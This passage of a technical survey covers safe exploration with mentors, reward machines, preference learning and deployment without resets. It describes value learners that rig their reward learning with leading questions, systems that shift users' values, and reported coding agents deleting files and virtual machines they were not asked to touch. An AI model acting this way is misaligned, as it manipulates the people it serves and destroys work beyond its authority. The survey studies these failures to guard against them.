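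These results, like the one by Plaut and colleagues, require a state that contains everything relevant. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, instead let the world and the mentor's policy depend on the whole history. Their agent takes the most probable models of the world until their combined probability reaches, say, 95%, and chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. It also draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. If the mentor does sufficiently better under these two models than the agent does in its worst case, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero, the agent lets the mentor act.

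Over time, the agent's prospects become at least as good as the mentor's would be from the same history, and the chance that it hands control to the mentor falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter give no rate for either. Cohen and colleagues prove similar results for a simpler agent called Mentee, but no safety guarantee. Cohen and Hutter do prove one for the pessimistic agent, which they call "Probably Respecting Precedent". If a program can recognise an event within given limits of time and memory, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never be the first to cause that event.

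To see why, suppose nobody has ever broken a promise. One possible world matches everything the agent has seen, but gives zero reward forever after the first broken promise. A sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps this world among those it considers, so its worst case for breaking a promise is zero reward, and it either does something else or hands control to the mentor. Nobody has to tell the agent that promises matter. However, the guarantee covers only the first breach. If the mentor breaks one promise by accident, the agent is no longer guaranteed to avoid breaking others.

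### When mentors err, tire or disagree

Plaut and colleagues allow the mentor to be suboptimal, but their agent never uses rewards, so it copies the mentor's errors and can't detect them. Their model also assumes that the mentor follows a single fixed policy, so it doesn't cover a mentor who answers differently when tired or two mentors who disagree.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) addresses some of these problems with an agent that has several mentors. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could fall as low as −L, where L is now a large number chosen by the designer. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects little gain from trying anything new compared with how much it could lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, and also at random times to learn what the mentors can do.

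On all but about T^(2/3) of the first T steps, the agent's prospects are at least nearly as good as they would be under the best mentor it calls on often enough. This comparison again starts from the history the agent has reached. The random handovers become rare only slowly. With γ = 0.9, the agent at the millionth step still has a 1% chance per step of handing control to a mentor for about 23 steps, so mentors act nearly a fifth of the time.

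The safety guarantee depends on the length of the shortest program that can recognise an event. If that length is K bits and L is at least 2^(K+C), where C is a constant, the agent never causes the event before a mentor does. If L is 1,000 times larger than necessary, the agent won't cause any of the first 36 occurrences, so it won't start breaking promises after mentors have broken only a few. But adding ten bits to K requires an L about 1,000 times larger, and the main terms in the performance bound grow with the square of L.

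Disagreement among mentors weakens this guarantee, because one careless mentor is enough to set a precedent. Ebtekar and Cohen note that mentors must also act safely in whatever situation the agent and the other mentors have left them. A mentor who doesn't know that a borrowed tool is due back may break the promise to return it, despite behaving impeccably otherwise. However, mentors need to know only one safe action in each situation, whereas a supervisor with a veto would have to recognise every dangerous plan the agent might propose.

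### Recognising the unfamiliar

Asking for help in unfamiliar situations works only if the agent can tell which situations are unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues argue that this requires only the distance to the nearest stored state, not a full understanding of how states are encoded. They give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide. If the risk of cancer rises abruptly above 3 mm, a good encoding should treat the two as dissimilar. This defense makes the assumption harder to satisfy, because the encoding must already reflect which small differences are dangerous. They acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs remains a major open problem.

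Ebtekar and Cohen define novelty without using distances. They count a moment as novel if a short program that reads the history would stop exactly there, as "stop at the first broken promise" would. This definition suits history-dependent preferences well, but no computer can run the resulting agent exactly. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark for practical methods, in which agents train without an expert and must then decide when to hand over control in changed environments.

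Plaut and colleagues also acknowledge that their bounds are barely sublinear when n is large. The rate is slow because answers have to cover an n-dimensional space, and they suggest that earlier demonstrations could remove much of that work. An earlier bound by Ortner and Ryabko, for infinite worlds where every error is recoverable, has the same exponent, so the slow rate isn't due to irreversibility.

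### When nobody is available to ask

Even a slowly growing number of questions may be too many for a human mentor. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) therefore adds a penalty to the objective for every call to an expert. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, remove the mentor and let the agent abstain instead. At each step, the agent either does nothing and receives zero reward, or follows an existing policy whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy is known to work in one familiar situation, and its reward changes gradually with distance from that situation.

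Their algorithm explores only within a limited distance of the familiar situation and stops wherever the evidence shows that acting is harmful. If the situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, its regret grows more slowly than T, though the bound again depends exponentially on the number of dimensions. If every situation is too far from the familiar one, the agent has no safe way to find out whether acting would be beneficial, and Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

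The model also assumes that the agent's choices don't affect later situations and that doing nothing is always safe. An agent can safely decline to borrow a tool, but once it has borrowed one, doing nothing breaks its promise to return it.

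## Learning history-dependent preferences from people

A mentor can help only by being present and acting. Researchers more often find out what people want by asking them to judge recordings of an agent's behaviour. In the usual method, a person sees two short recordings and says which is better. The learner then fits step rewards to these choices and trains an agent to maximise them. This suits problems with permanent mistakes, because people can judge a broken promise in a simulation without anyone breaking a real one. But it assumes that a judgement is a sum of step rewards, each of which depends only on the present state and action.

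### How a sum misreads an order

Let R be the sum of the step rewards in a recording. The standard model, named after Bradley and Terry, gives the probability that a person prefers recording A to recording B as

P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) point out in *Preference Transformer* that most earlier work on learning from such choices uses this formula with a Markovian reward.

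Suppose a tool's owner wants the agent to ask before taking the tool from the shed, and the state records only where the agent is:

| Recording | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks first | house: ask | house: walk to shed | shed: take tool | shed: walk to house |
| Asks afterwards | house: walk to shed | shed: take tool | shed: walk to house | house: ask |

Both recordings contain the same four state-action pairs, so their total rewards are equal whatever reward each pair is given. The model therefore predicts that the owner will choose each recording half the time, but the owner always chooses the one where the agent asks first. Collecting more of these choices doesn't help, because no change to the rewards can change the prediction.

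Other comparisons can lead the model to assign a high probability to a wrong prediction. Suppose the owner prefers asking first to doing nothing, and doing nothing to asking afterwards. Doing nothing scores 0, and nine in ten comparisons involve the agent that asks first. The best fit then gives both four-step recordings a score of log 9, or about 2.2. The model therefore predicts a 90% chance that the owner would prefer asking afterwards to doing nothing, though the owner never would. An agent that maximises these rewards has no reason to ask first rather than afterwards.

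### Fitting a hidden memory

One remedy is to let the learner infer its own memory state. Early and colleagues use one score for each whole recording and treat the task as multiple instance learning, in which each label belongs to a bag of items. The recording is the bag and its steps are the items, so the learner must divide the score among the steps. It uses an LSTM, a neural network that carries a list of numbers, its memory state, from one step to the next. Training adjusts the network so that its predicted rewards for the steps of each recording add up as closely as possible to that recording's score.

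The most successful version predicts each step reward directly and passes the present state and action to the output, so the memory only has to hold information about earlier steps. Another version predicts the total score so far and uses the difference between successive totals as the step reward. In the task where a treasure counts only after the agent has found a key, both versions had a mean squared error of about 0.4 on the total score, compared with 7.8 for a network without memory. On the step rewards, the direct version had an error of 0.001, while the version that takes differences had an error of 0.010, almost as high as the 0.011 of the network without memory. A model can therefore predict people's verdicts well and still give an agent poor step rewards to learn from.

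Early and colleagues then trained agents on the learned rewards, with the learned memory added to the state. In two of the five tasks, agents trained with the direct version did better than agents that had the true rewards and memory. But a program produced all the scores, and the researchers limited the memory to two numbers because they knew that two were enough. The memory also reset at the start of each episode, unlike an owner's memory of a broken promise.

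Kim and colleagues keep the choice between two recordings but replace the sum with

R = Σ wₜ · r(everything up to step t)

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, computes both the rewards and the weights. The weight wₜ can depend on the entire recording, including later steps, and the weights add up to 1. They let the model reflect people's sensitivity to remarkable moments. The researchers made the choices themselves, between 100 and 1,000 per task, and compared agents that they trained with different rewards. The first two rows below give scores relative to an expert's, and the last gives success rates in per cent:

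| Tasks | True reward | Learned, no memory | Learned, LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking robots | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The advantage is large in the mazes and small for the robot arm. The Preference Transformer also did well when a program made the choices from a Markovian reward, so the advantage doesn't prove that the researchers' preferences depended on history. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model's rewards guide the agent better along the way. A hopping robot that had to do two backflips in one jump is a clearer case, since the reward has to depend on how many rotations the robot has completed. The robot learned to do this from 300 choices, while an agent with a Markovian reward failed.

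The agent's reward leaves out the weights the model has learned. This is right if the weights reflect only what caught the judge's attention, but wrong if the judge cares more about the heavily weighted moments. The judge's choices alone can't show which is true. The reward also depends only on a fixed number of recent steps, so a promise broken before then no longer affects it. In the main experiments, the agent chose its actions from the present state alone, so it couldn't act differently after two histories that led to the same state, even if they earned it different rewards.

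Kim and colleagues note that the reward model for a language model is usually a transformer. If it reads the whole conversation, the state is the full history, and any preference about the conversation is Markovian. But the judge has to see the whole conversation too. Someone who sees only the last two replies can't tell that one breaks a promise made ten turns earlier. If the preference between two replies reverses depending on the earlier conversation, the reversal is directly observable only when judges compare the same two replies after different conversations. If each pair appears after only one conversation, the reward model has to infer the reversal from similar cases.

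### Inferring the machine by asking questions

It is hard to see what a neural network remembers. The other remedy, inferring an explicit reward machine, avoids this problem. A classic method is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987 and others later adapted to Mealy machines, automata that produce an output for every input. It assumes a teacher who can say what rewards a given sequence of labels produces and whether a proposed machine is correct. If the machine is wrong, the teacher gives a sequence on which it fails.

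The learner keeps the answers in a table with a row for each history and a column for each continuation. Suppose, as before, that failing to return the tool within three steps of borrowing it costs 10 points, and that "idle" means neither borrowing nor returning. The entries below are the total rewards during the continuation:

| History | Idle 1 step | Idle 2 steps | Idle 3 steps | Borrow, then idle 3 steps |
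|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| borrow | 0 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| borrow, idle 1 step | 0 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| borrow, idle 2 steps | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| borrow, idle 3 steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

L* treats histories with identical rows as the same memory state, so these five rows give the machine's five states. The learner then extends each history by one label. If an extended history's row differs from all existing rows, the learner adds a memory state. If two histories with identical rows lead to different rows after the same label, it adds a column that separates them. Once neither happens, it proposes a machine. With three possible labels per step, the extended table for this example has 16 rows and 64 entries.

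A clean record and a broken promise differ only in the last column, so to tell them apart, the learner has to know what happens if the agent borrows a tool again and is late again. All 16 sequences in that column include a broken promise.

*Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2020) uses the environment as the teacher. The agent is given the environment's dynamics but not its rewards. To learn the rewards for a sequence of labels, the agent has to produce that sequence, so it computes the strategy most likely to do so and resets whenever it gets a different sequence. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 44 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success.

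Since nobody can confirm that a proposed machine is correct, the agent acts on it until a reward contradicts it. If the machine predicts a lower average reward than a human expert says is achievable, the agent instead acts at random until it finds an error. Rens and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, an agent acting on its machine either earns the average reward the machine predicts or finds a counterexample. The machine may still be wrong about situations the agent's policy never reaches. The proof relies on resetting both the world and the memory, which makes the product process communicating.

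With a real owner, the agent would have to break promises to fill in the last column. The owner could instead answer questions about imagined sequences, which avoids the harm but depends on how well people predict their own reactions. An owner may say a late return would be unforgivable and then forgive it when it happens.

### Noisy rewards and noisy labels

L* also requires consistent answers. If the same sequence of labels earns 9 points one day and 11 the next, no ordinary reward machine fits both. Even when no answers conflict, a learner may keep adding memory states to explain random variation.

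*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025), an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, lets each transition of a reward machine give a random reward. The learner knows the most a reward can deviate from its expected value, and accepts a machine if every observed reward is within that distance of the machine's expected reward. When a new observation doesn't fit, the learner first tries to adjust the machine's rewards. If that fails, it searches for the smallest machine that fits all the counterexamples so far, starting with one memory state.

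The learner provably converges to a machine with the correct expected rewards, provided that the noise doesn't hide a real difference. For example, suppose an owner's penalty for lateness varies by up to 2 points either way, while two other events always carry penalties of exactly 0 and 1. Those two penalties both fit within 2 points of a single value, so the learner may never tell the events apart.

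In a simulated mining task with fluctuating prices, the method learned faster than one that replayed each surprising sequence 20 times and averaged the results. In a farming task, the replaying method got stuck because it couldn't reproduce the same sequence even five times. An older method that didn't account for noise ran out of time in both tasks as it tried to build larger and larger machines.

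Label errors cause a different problem. Suppose a sensor detects 99% of visits to a coffee machine and gives a false alarm on 1% of other squares. If only 2 of 108 squares have a coffee machine, a detection has only a 65% chance of being correct. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the agent a probability for each memory state, updated after every step. To learn the reward machine, the method draws ten possible label sequences from each noisy recording. A logic solver then looks for a simple reward machine that explains most of the sequences.

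Because the solver may leave some sequences unexplained, it can treat a rare but real event as noise. Parac and colleagues reduce this risk by generating extra examples from the machine learned so far. These examples preserve rare events that the machine already covers, but they can't recover one that the solver missed from the start.

With 90% confidence in the sensor for the first required event, the method did about as well as agents with a correct hand-written machine in three tasks on a simulated office floor. A method that ignored noise did well with perfect sensors but much worse with imperfect ones. At 80% confidence, agents could learn to visit up to three places in order, but performance began to fall at four places and dropped sharply at five. If each detection is correct 80% of the time, all five detections in a sequence are correct only 33% of the time.

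The learned machine did better than the hand-written one when all three relevant sensors were noisy. With the hand-written machine, small chances of a false detection added up until the agent seemed to have finished the task. These chances added up more slowly with the learned machine.

Corazza and colleagues assume that the labels are correct, while Parac and colleagues assume that the agent knows for certain whether it has succeeded. A human judge may miss events and also score inconsistently, and neither method handles both kinds of noise.

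### What judgements leave open

Even perfect judgements may not identify the machine. An owner who stops forgiving after the tenth late return gives the same judgements as one who always forgives, as long as no recording contains ten late returns. For any finite set of recordings, some larger machine fits the judgements just as well but differs on longer recordings.

A known limit on the number of memory states solves this in principle. Two different machines with at most n states each must give different rewards on some sequence of at most 2n − 1 labels. With five states and three labels, knowing the step rewards for all 19,683 sequences of nine labels would be enough. If the limit is too low, the learner may stop too early.

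Choosing the smallest machine that fits, as many methods do, can also leave out part of what people want. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) infers machines without being told which events matter. It looks for cases where the same step earned different rewards and finds the smallest memory that explains the difference. In one task, an agent had to collect coffee and mail in either order and take both to an office. A full machine needs four memory states (neither, coffee only, mail only and both), but the learned machines averaged about 3.2. The agent sometimes settled on one order and never learned about the other. It still performed optimally, so its performance did not reveal that the machine was incomplete. If someone later moved the mail so that the other order became faster, the machine could mislead the agent.

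Rare events are easy to miss. If one loan in a thousand ends in a late return, 500 recorded loans have a 61% chance of including none, in which case researchers learn nothing about lateness from the owner's judgements. They can stage late returns in a simulator, but only if they think to test for lateness.

It also helps to know when the judge's opinion changed. If only totals are known, a penalty of 10 points at the moment of a breach looks the same as 5 points then and 5 at the next step, unless some recording stops in between. Hyde and Santos measured how much step-by-step rewards can help in a simulated breakfast task with several dependent stages. Their method needed about 6 recordings and 4 seconds of computation with rewards at each stage, compared with about 22 recordings and 18 minutes when the whole reward came at the end.

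### Separating goals from beliefs about the future

A recording usually stops before the task is finished, so the judge may also consider what will happen next. Suppose an owner wants the tool home quickly, and each step scores −1. Recording A shows the agent taking one step along a woodland path, and recording B shows it taking two steps along a road. The owner believes that the path has six steps left and the road three. A is better on the recorded steps alone, at −1 against −2, but B is better when the expected remaining steps are included, at −5 against −7.

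If the path actually has only two steps left, a learner that attributes the owner's choice to the visible steps may wrongly conclude that the owner dislikes the path. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, instead score a recording by its bootstrapped return:

Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T)

Here s_T is the state in which the recording ends, and V is the judge's estimate of what follows, which may be wrong. The learner can separate r from V because r counts at every step and V only at the end. It can then discard V and combine r with its own, better knowledge of the map.

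They prove that this works when the judge's preferences over complete futures have a Markovian reward and the judge compares recordings by imagining how they would continue. The starting state must also have no effect on how often each state occurs in the long run of the imagined future. Then some r and V reproduce all the judge's comparisons, and any r that can reproduce them with some V also ranks complete futures correctly.

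In an experiment on a grid of 25 squares, two simulated judges wanted a robot to reach the same corner, but one believed the robot could walk through a wall and come out on the opposite side. After about 15,000 choices between three-step recordings, the learned reward was within about 0.1 of the true one for both judges, on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both recordings ended in the same square, because V then cancels out.

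For a history-dependent preference, r and V must also depend on the memory state, and a permanent breach then violates the theorem's condition. Suppose the judge expects a careful agent to earn 1 point per step forever and an agent with a broken promise to earn nothing. The difference between their expected totals grows without limit, so no finite V can represent it. If the two recordings are instead chosen to start with a clean record and end in the same memory state, either both contain a permanent breach or neither does, so comparing them can't show how much the owner minds the breach.

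### When a best policy exists without a reward

All these methods describe a preference with numbers, which isn't always possible. Suppose an owner wants to maximize the chance that the agent keeps its promise, and cares about the shelf only to break ties. A kept promise without a shelf ranks between a kept promise with a shelf and a broken promise. But no gamble between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one, because any risk of a broken promise makes the gamble worse. This violates continuity, so no reward can express the preference, even one that depends on the whole history.

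*Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2024) proves that optimal policies can exist, and satisfy step-by-step equations much like Bellman's, even when no reward can express the goal. The paper uses a model called a Direct Preference Process, which replaces the reward with a preference over courses of events and lets the next observation depend on the whole history.

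In a task with a fixed number of steps and finitely many actions and observations, a best policy exists if preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, though the policy may have to remember the full history. At the last step, completeness and transitivity ensure that after each possible history some action is at least as good as all the others. Independence ensures that switching to that action after one history never makes the whole plan worse. Repeating this argument backwards through the earlier steps gives a best policy. Transitivity can fail if the learner pools several people's choices by majority vote. If three people rank three plans as ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so no plan is best.

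Even when a best policy exists, a learner may not be able to find it from a limited number of samples. The rare delays that made the deadline promise unlearnable are a problem here even for a single trip, because an owner who puts the promise first prefers the safer route no matter how small the difference in risk.

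## Value learners whose goal depends on their own history

Most methods for learning preferences from people first fit a reward and then train an agent to maximise it. If a system instead keeps learning what people want while it acts, its actions affect the evidence it learns from. Its goal then depends on its history, even if the person's own reward is Markovian.

### A belief is a memory state

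Suppose a tool's owner has always wanted the agent to leave the tool in one particular place, either on the doorstep or with a neighbour. Her reward depends only on where the agent leaves it, but the agent ranks first whichever place she has named. If the state records only where the tool is, a history in which she said "doorstep" and one in which she said "neighbour" end in the same state, but the agent's ranking reverses. The agent's preference is therefore history-dependent by the two-histories test, although the owner's is not.

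Write θ for a candidate reward and b(θ | h) for the probability that the learner gives it after history h. The reward it expects from action a in the present state s is then

r̄(h, a) = Σ b(θ | h) · r_θ(s, a)

Every r_θ is Markovian, but the weights depend on the whole history. The same asymmetry appears in assistance games, in which a person and an assistant share a reward that only the person knows. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) explain in *AssistanceZero* that the person has an optimal policy depending only on the state and θ, while the assistant's policy must depend on the history. Adding the belief b to the state makes the expected reward Markovian again. The belief is the memory state, and the pairs (s, b) form the product process.

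Unlike the countdown for a borrowed tool, this memory has no simple update rule. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that how the belief changes depends on the person's whole policy, because the learner has to know how likely each answer was under each θ. If the owner agrees with whatever anyone suggests, her agreement carries no information, and a learner that treats it as evidence can choose what it comes to believe by choosing what to suggest.

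### Steering the answer

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study a learner that works out its reward and maximises it in the same unbroken life. They describe the learning process, ρ, as a rule that gives each candidate reward R a probability after a complete history h. The value of a policy π is

V(π) = Σ P(h | π) · Σ P(R | h, ρ) · R(h)

where the first sum runs over histories and the second over rewards. The learner scores its whole life by the reward it ends up believing in. It can therefore raise V by earning more under a given reward, or by ending up with a reward that is easier to satisfy.

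Suppose the agent needs the tool for a long job and thinks the owner is equally likely to be easy-going or strict about late returns:

| | Keep the tool and finish the job | Return it on time |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-going owner | 10 | 1 |
| Strict owner | −10 | 1 |

If the agent asks a plain question, it gets a true answer, and its expected score is ½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5. It could instead ask "You don't mind if it's a bit late, do you?" Both kinds of owner politely answer "no" to this 90% of the time. If the agent treats that answer as the truth, it expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1, so it prefers the leading question. Its real expected score is only 0.1, because it keeps the tool 90% of the time and half of those owners are strict.

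Armstrong and colleagues call a process riggable if the learner's policy can change the reward it expects, on average, to end up with. Here the average probability of "easy-going" is 0.5 after the plain question and 0.9 after the leading one. They also define a stricter standard. A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward depends only on facts about the environment, μ, which the learner can discover but not change:

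P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

In the example, μ is the kind of owner. Both kinds give the polite answer equally often, so by Bayes' rule hearing it leaves the probability of each kind at ½. After the leading question, the agent's best choice is therefore to return the tool on time, which earns 1 point. The plain question is worth 5.5 points, so the agent no longer has an incentive to ask the leading one.

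Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still go wrong. Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid where an agent can ask its mother or father whether to become a banker or a doctor. Collecting money earns 10 points if "banker" is right, collecting a stethoscope earns 1 point if "doctor" is right, and each step subtracts 0.1. The standard agent gives each career a 50% chance of being right until it asks a parent, then believes the first answer it gets. The other agent's goal is to follow the career its mother would name if asked, which the researchers stipulate to be correct.

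| What the agent knows beforehand | What the standard agent does | Score it expects | True score | Score of the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Nothing: all four pairs of answers are equally likely | asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

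In the first row, the standard agent takes a detour to hear an answer it already knows, although going straight to the money would score higher under both rewards. In the second row, it avoids asking a question because it already knows what the answer would be. The process in the third row is unriggable because each parent says "banker" half the time, but the agent can still choose which parent's answer counts.

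The other agent illustrates a general fix. The designer picks a default policy, such as asking the plain question, and defines the right reward as the one the learning process would have reached under that policy. The agent then learns nothing useful by asking a leading question. But the designer must decide in advance what counts as a proper question, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

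An uninfluenceable learning process can still allow for forgiveness, because Armstrong and colleagues define rewards over complete histories. One candidate reward could be "lateness stops mattering once the owner accepts an apology". Under this reward, an agent can earn more by apologising, without changing which reward is right. Talking the owner into believing that she never minded lateness would instead be an attempt to change which reward is right.

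### When the person really changes

People's values change, sometimes because of what a system does to them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting θ change along with the state. In its example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it changes his values, and he rates each later one at +100. If the system scores every step by Bob's values at that step, the total score for converting him is positive from the third step onwards.

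Adding θ to the state makes such a reward Markovian, but it doesn't settle whether the earlier or the later Bob should judge the outcome. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including scoring everything by the person's initial values, by their final values, or by the values they would have had without the system. Every objective either encourages influence that seems objectionable or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy.

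They also prove that if a one-way change in a person's values makes the best long-run average higher than any policy can achieve without the change, then causing it is optimal for a long enough horizon. This conflicts with the earlier remedy for recoverable mistakes, which was to let the learner look further ahead as it got older, because a longer horizon makes one-off losses negligible, including the loss from changing what the person wants. A short horizon isn't safe either, since a system that looks one step ahead will offer clickbait that the user later regrets.

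Value learners have regret guarantees if preferences don't react to the learner. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies T rounds in which a person sees the current preference and acts, and the assistant sees only that action before responding. The preference can change every round, but the whole sequence is fixed before play begins. Regret is measured against 63% of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. It grows as T^(3/4), or as √T if the person and assistant agree on a code beforehand.

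If preferences can react to earlier rounds, the guarantee fails. With nine human actions and ten possible preferences, an adversary can limit the pair to an average of half a point per round, which is less than 63% of the 0.9 or more that the best fixed policies would have earned. But an adversary always chooses the preference that is hardest for the pair, and an owner who reacts in a simple, predictable way may be much easier to learn. The setting also assumes that rounds have no lasting effect on the world, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave long interactions under one preference as an open problem.

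### The argument from permanent wrongs

History-dependent values and a learner that doesn't know them combine into the following argument:

1. Some people's values record permanent wrongs, and a recorded wrong lowers what the agent can earn at every later step.
2. The learner does not know in advance which acts count as such wrongs.
3. To find out by trial, it has to commit the act, which puts it on the record.
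4. Therefore, no learner that relies on trial alone can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T for all such people.

Suppose an agent earns 2 points a day if it returns every tool on time. An easy-going owner gives it 3 points a day if it is sometimes late, but a strict owner gives it no points after the first late return. An agent that is never late earns 1 point a day less than it could with the easy-going owner, and one that is late even once earns 2 points a day less from then on than it could with the strict owner. The owners behave identically until the first late return, so the earlier proof with two indistinguishable worlds applies.

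People often forgive, which counts against the first premise. If they did so reliably, the regret bounds for communicating processes would apply again. But a guarantee has to cover the least forgiving owner in its class. Trust may never fully recover after deception, and someone who has died cannot forgive a broken promise. The argument therefore covers fewer acts, perhaps far fewer, but it still covers some.

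The second premise looks weak for a system that has learned from vast amounts of human writing, which covers theft, betrayal and the destruction of irreplaceable things. This objection seems right for serious and familiar wrongs. The remaining unknowns are usually particular facts, such as whether this owner minds or whether that folder holds the only copy. A good prior also protects people only on average. In the example, being late is worth the risk whenever the chance of a strict owner is below one in three. An agent that correctly puts that chance at 10% will be late with every owner and will wrong the one in ten who is strict.

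Van Roy doubts that designers can gather enough data beforehand when the environment and preferences are complex, and recommends learning about the reward while acting. Van Roy's example is a genie that asks King Midas whether he wants even his food to turn to gold. The genie learns by asking, which is compatible with the argument, rather than by trial.

Simulation is the most practical answer to the third premise, because a mistake made there doesn't become part of anyone's history. It can work even when the simulation includes a person. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to build houses in the game Minecraft with a simulated human, without telling it which house the human wanted. In tests on new houses, the assistant reduced the simulated human's actions from 200 to 158, and together they built slightly more of each house. It also helped real players. But its reward was the change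 in distance from the goal, so it lost 1 point for placing a wrong block and regained the point when the block was removed. The assistant could build a wall too high, see the player knock off a block, and then correct the rest itself, because a corrected error had no lasting effect on the reward.

Someone still has to specify how a simulated owner reacts to a breach, and checks on physical recovery won't reveal it. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) saves a simulated robot's state and searches for a way back to the starting conditions. Such a search would correctly find that a tool returned late is back in the shed, but it wouldn't show how the owner reacts to the delay.

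Every job ends, so the agent's total loss is limited, but this limit is not evidence of learning. Over 100 days with the strict owner, the agent can lose at most 200 points, and a learner that wrongs the owner on the first day also stays within that limit. A finite horizon can also leave harm uncounted. If the count stops when the task ends, the agent loses no points for a deletion that the owner discovers a week later.

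### Trained with resets, deployed without them

Developers have good reason to train language-model agents where mistakes don't last. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends training web agents on a sandboxed copy of a site, because an agent exploring a live one could press a delete button thousands of times. On the live system, risky actions should need a person's approval. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 system card* (2025) describes GPT-5-Codex, a coding model trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks in a variety of environments and then made available on users' own computers. Training attempts of this kind normally start from a fresh copy of the environment, while a user's files carry over from one task to the next.

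OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company's coding models were more likely to try destructive actions when they encountered edits a user had made while they were working. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. This supports the case for simulation, but the developers had to notice the problem before they could simulate it.

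In July 2026, after the release of a later model, GPT-5.6, several users reported that it had deleted their files or databases. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a developer whose agent finished its task, then began a cleanup he hadn't requested and deleted files from his home directory. He recovered them from backups. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), said that such deletions mostly happened when users had given the model full access without a sandbox and it tried to redefine the home directory but deleted it by mistake.

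鹭羽 (2026), in *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac*, retells a case from GPT-5.6's system card that is closer to the second premise. A user asked the model to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. It couldn't find them, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped their running processes and deleted working files. Unsaved work on one of those machines may have been permanently lost.

These incidents are documented, but a handful of reports doesn't give a failure rate or establish that training with resets was the cause. Sottiaux blamed a mistaken path, and the system card blamed an overly loose reading of instructions. It is reasonable to infer that an agent that has only worked on fresh copies has had little reason to learn caution, but testing this would require comparing models trained with and without lasting consequences.

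The closest measurements come from simulated robots. Shaik and Venkataraman had a robot arm move objects near the edge of a table. As the goal moved closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with the object permanently out of reach rose from 10% to 95% without resets and stayed at zero with them. The share was also zero without resets when a shelf within reach caught the falling objects, so irreversibility caused the failures, not the difficulty of the task. In a related navigation task, one method that planned with a learned model eventually found a way past a trap, but only after falling into it while exploring.

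This experiment removed resets during *learning*, whereas a language-model agent usually loses them after training. The results are therefore more relevant to agents that keep learning by trial and error after deployment. For an agent that has stopped learning, the concern is that small risks accumulate. If each step carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of permanent failure, a training episode of 100 steps fails 1% of the time, but a run of 10,000 steps on a real system fails 63% of the time.

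Deployed agents can also lose their own record of the past. *Revisable by Design* (2026) observes that developers can always roll back an agent's beliefs by truncating its context, but can't always roll back the world. This is a problem for promises, because the agent forgets them and the owner does not. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) cites a system that keeps a separate log of irreversible effects, so that an agent restored from a checkpoint doesn't repeat them. The paper itself proposes a register of how far each type of action can be undone. Software can look this up without consulting a model, but writing the entries still takes human judgement.

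Several guarantees therefore do not carry over from the sandbox to the user's computer. Regret bounds over episodes rely on resets, which the user's computer does not provide. Bounds for communicating processes require that every state be reachable from every other, so they do not hold if the agent can wrong the user permanently. Q-learning's convergence theorem applies to the process the learner trained in, so the resulting policy may be poor for a user who remembers what the simulated one forgot. An uninfluenceable learning process can become riggable if real users answer leading questions differently from the people in its model. Even in the sandbox, the guarantees apply to language-model agents mostly by analogy, because the proofs cover tables of estimates and restricted classes of models, not large neural networks.
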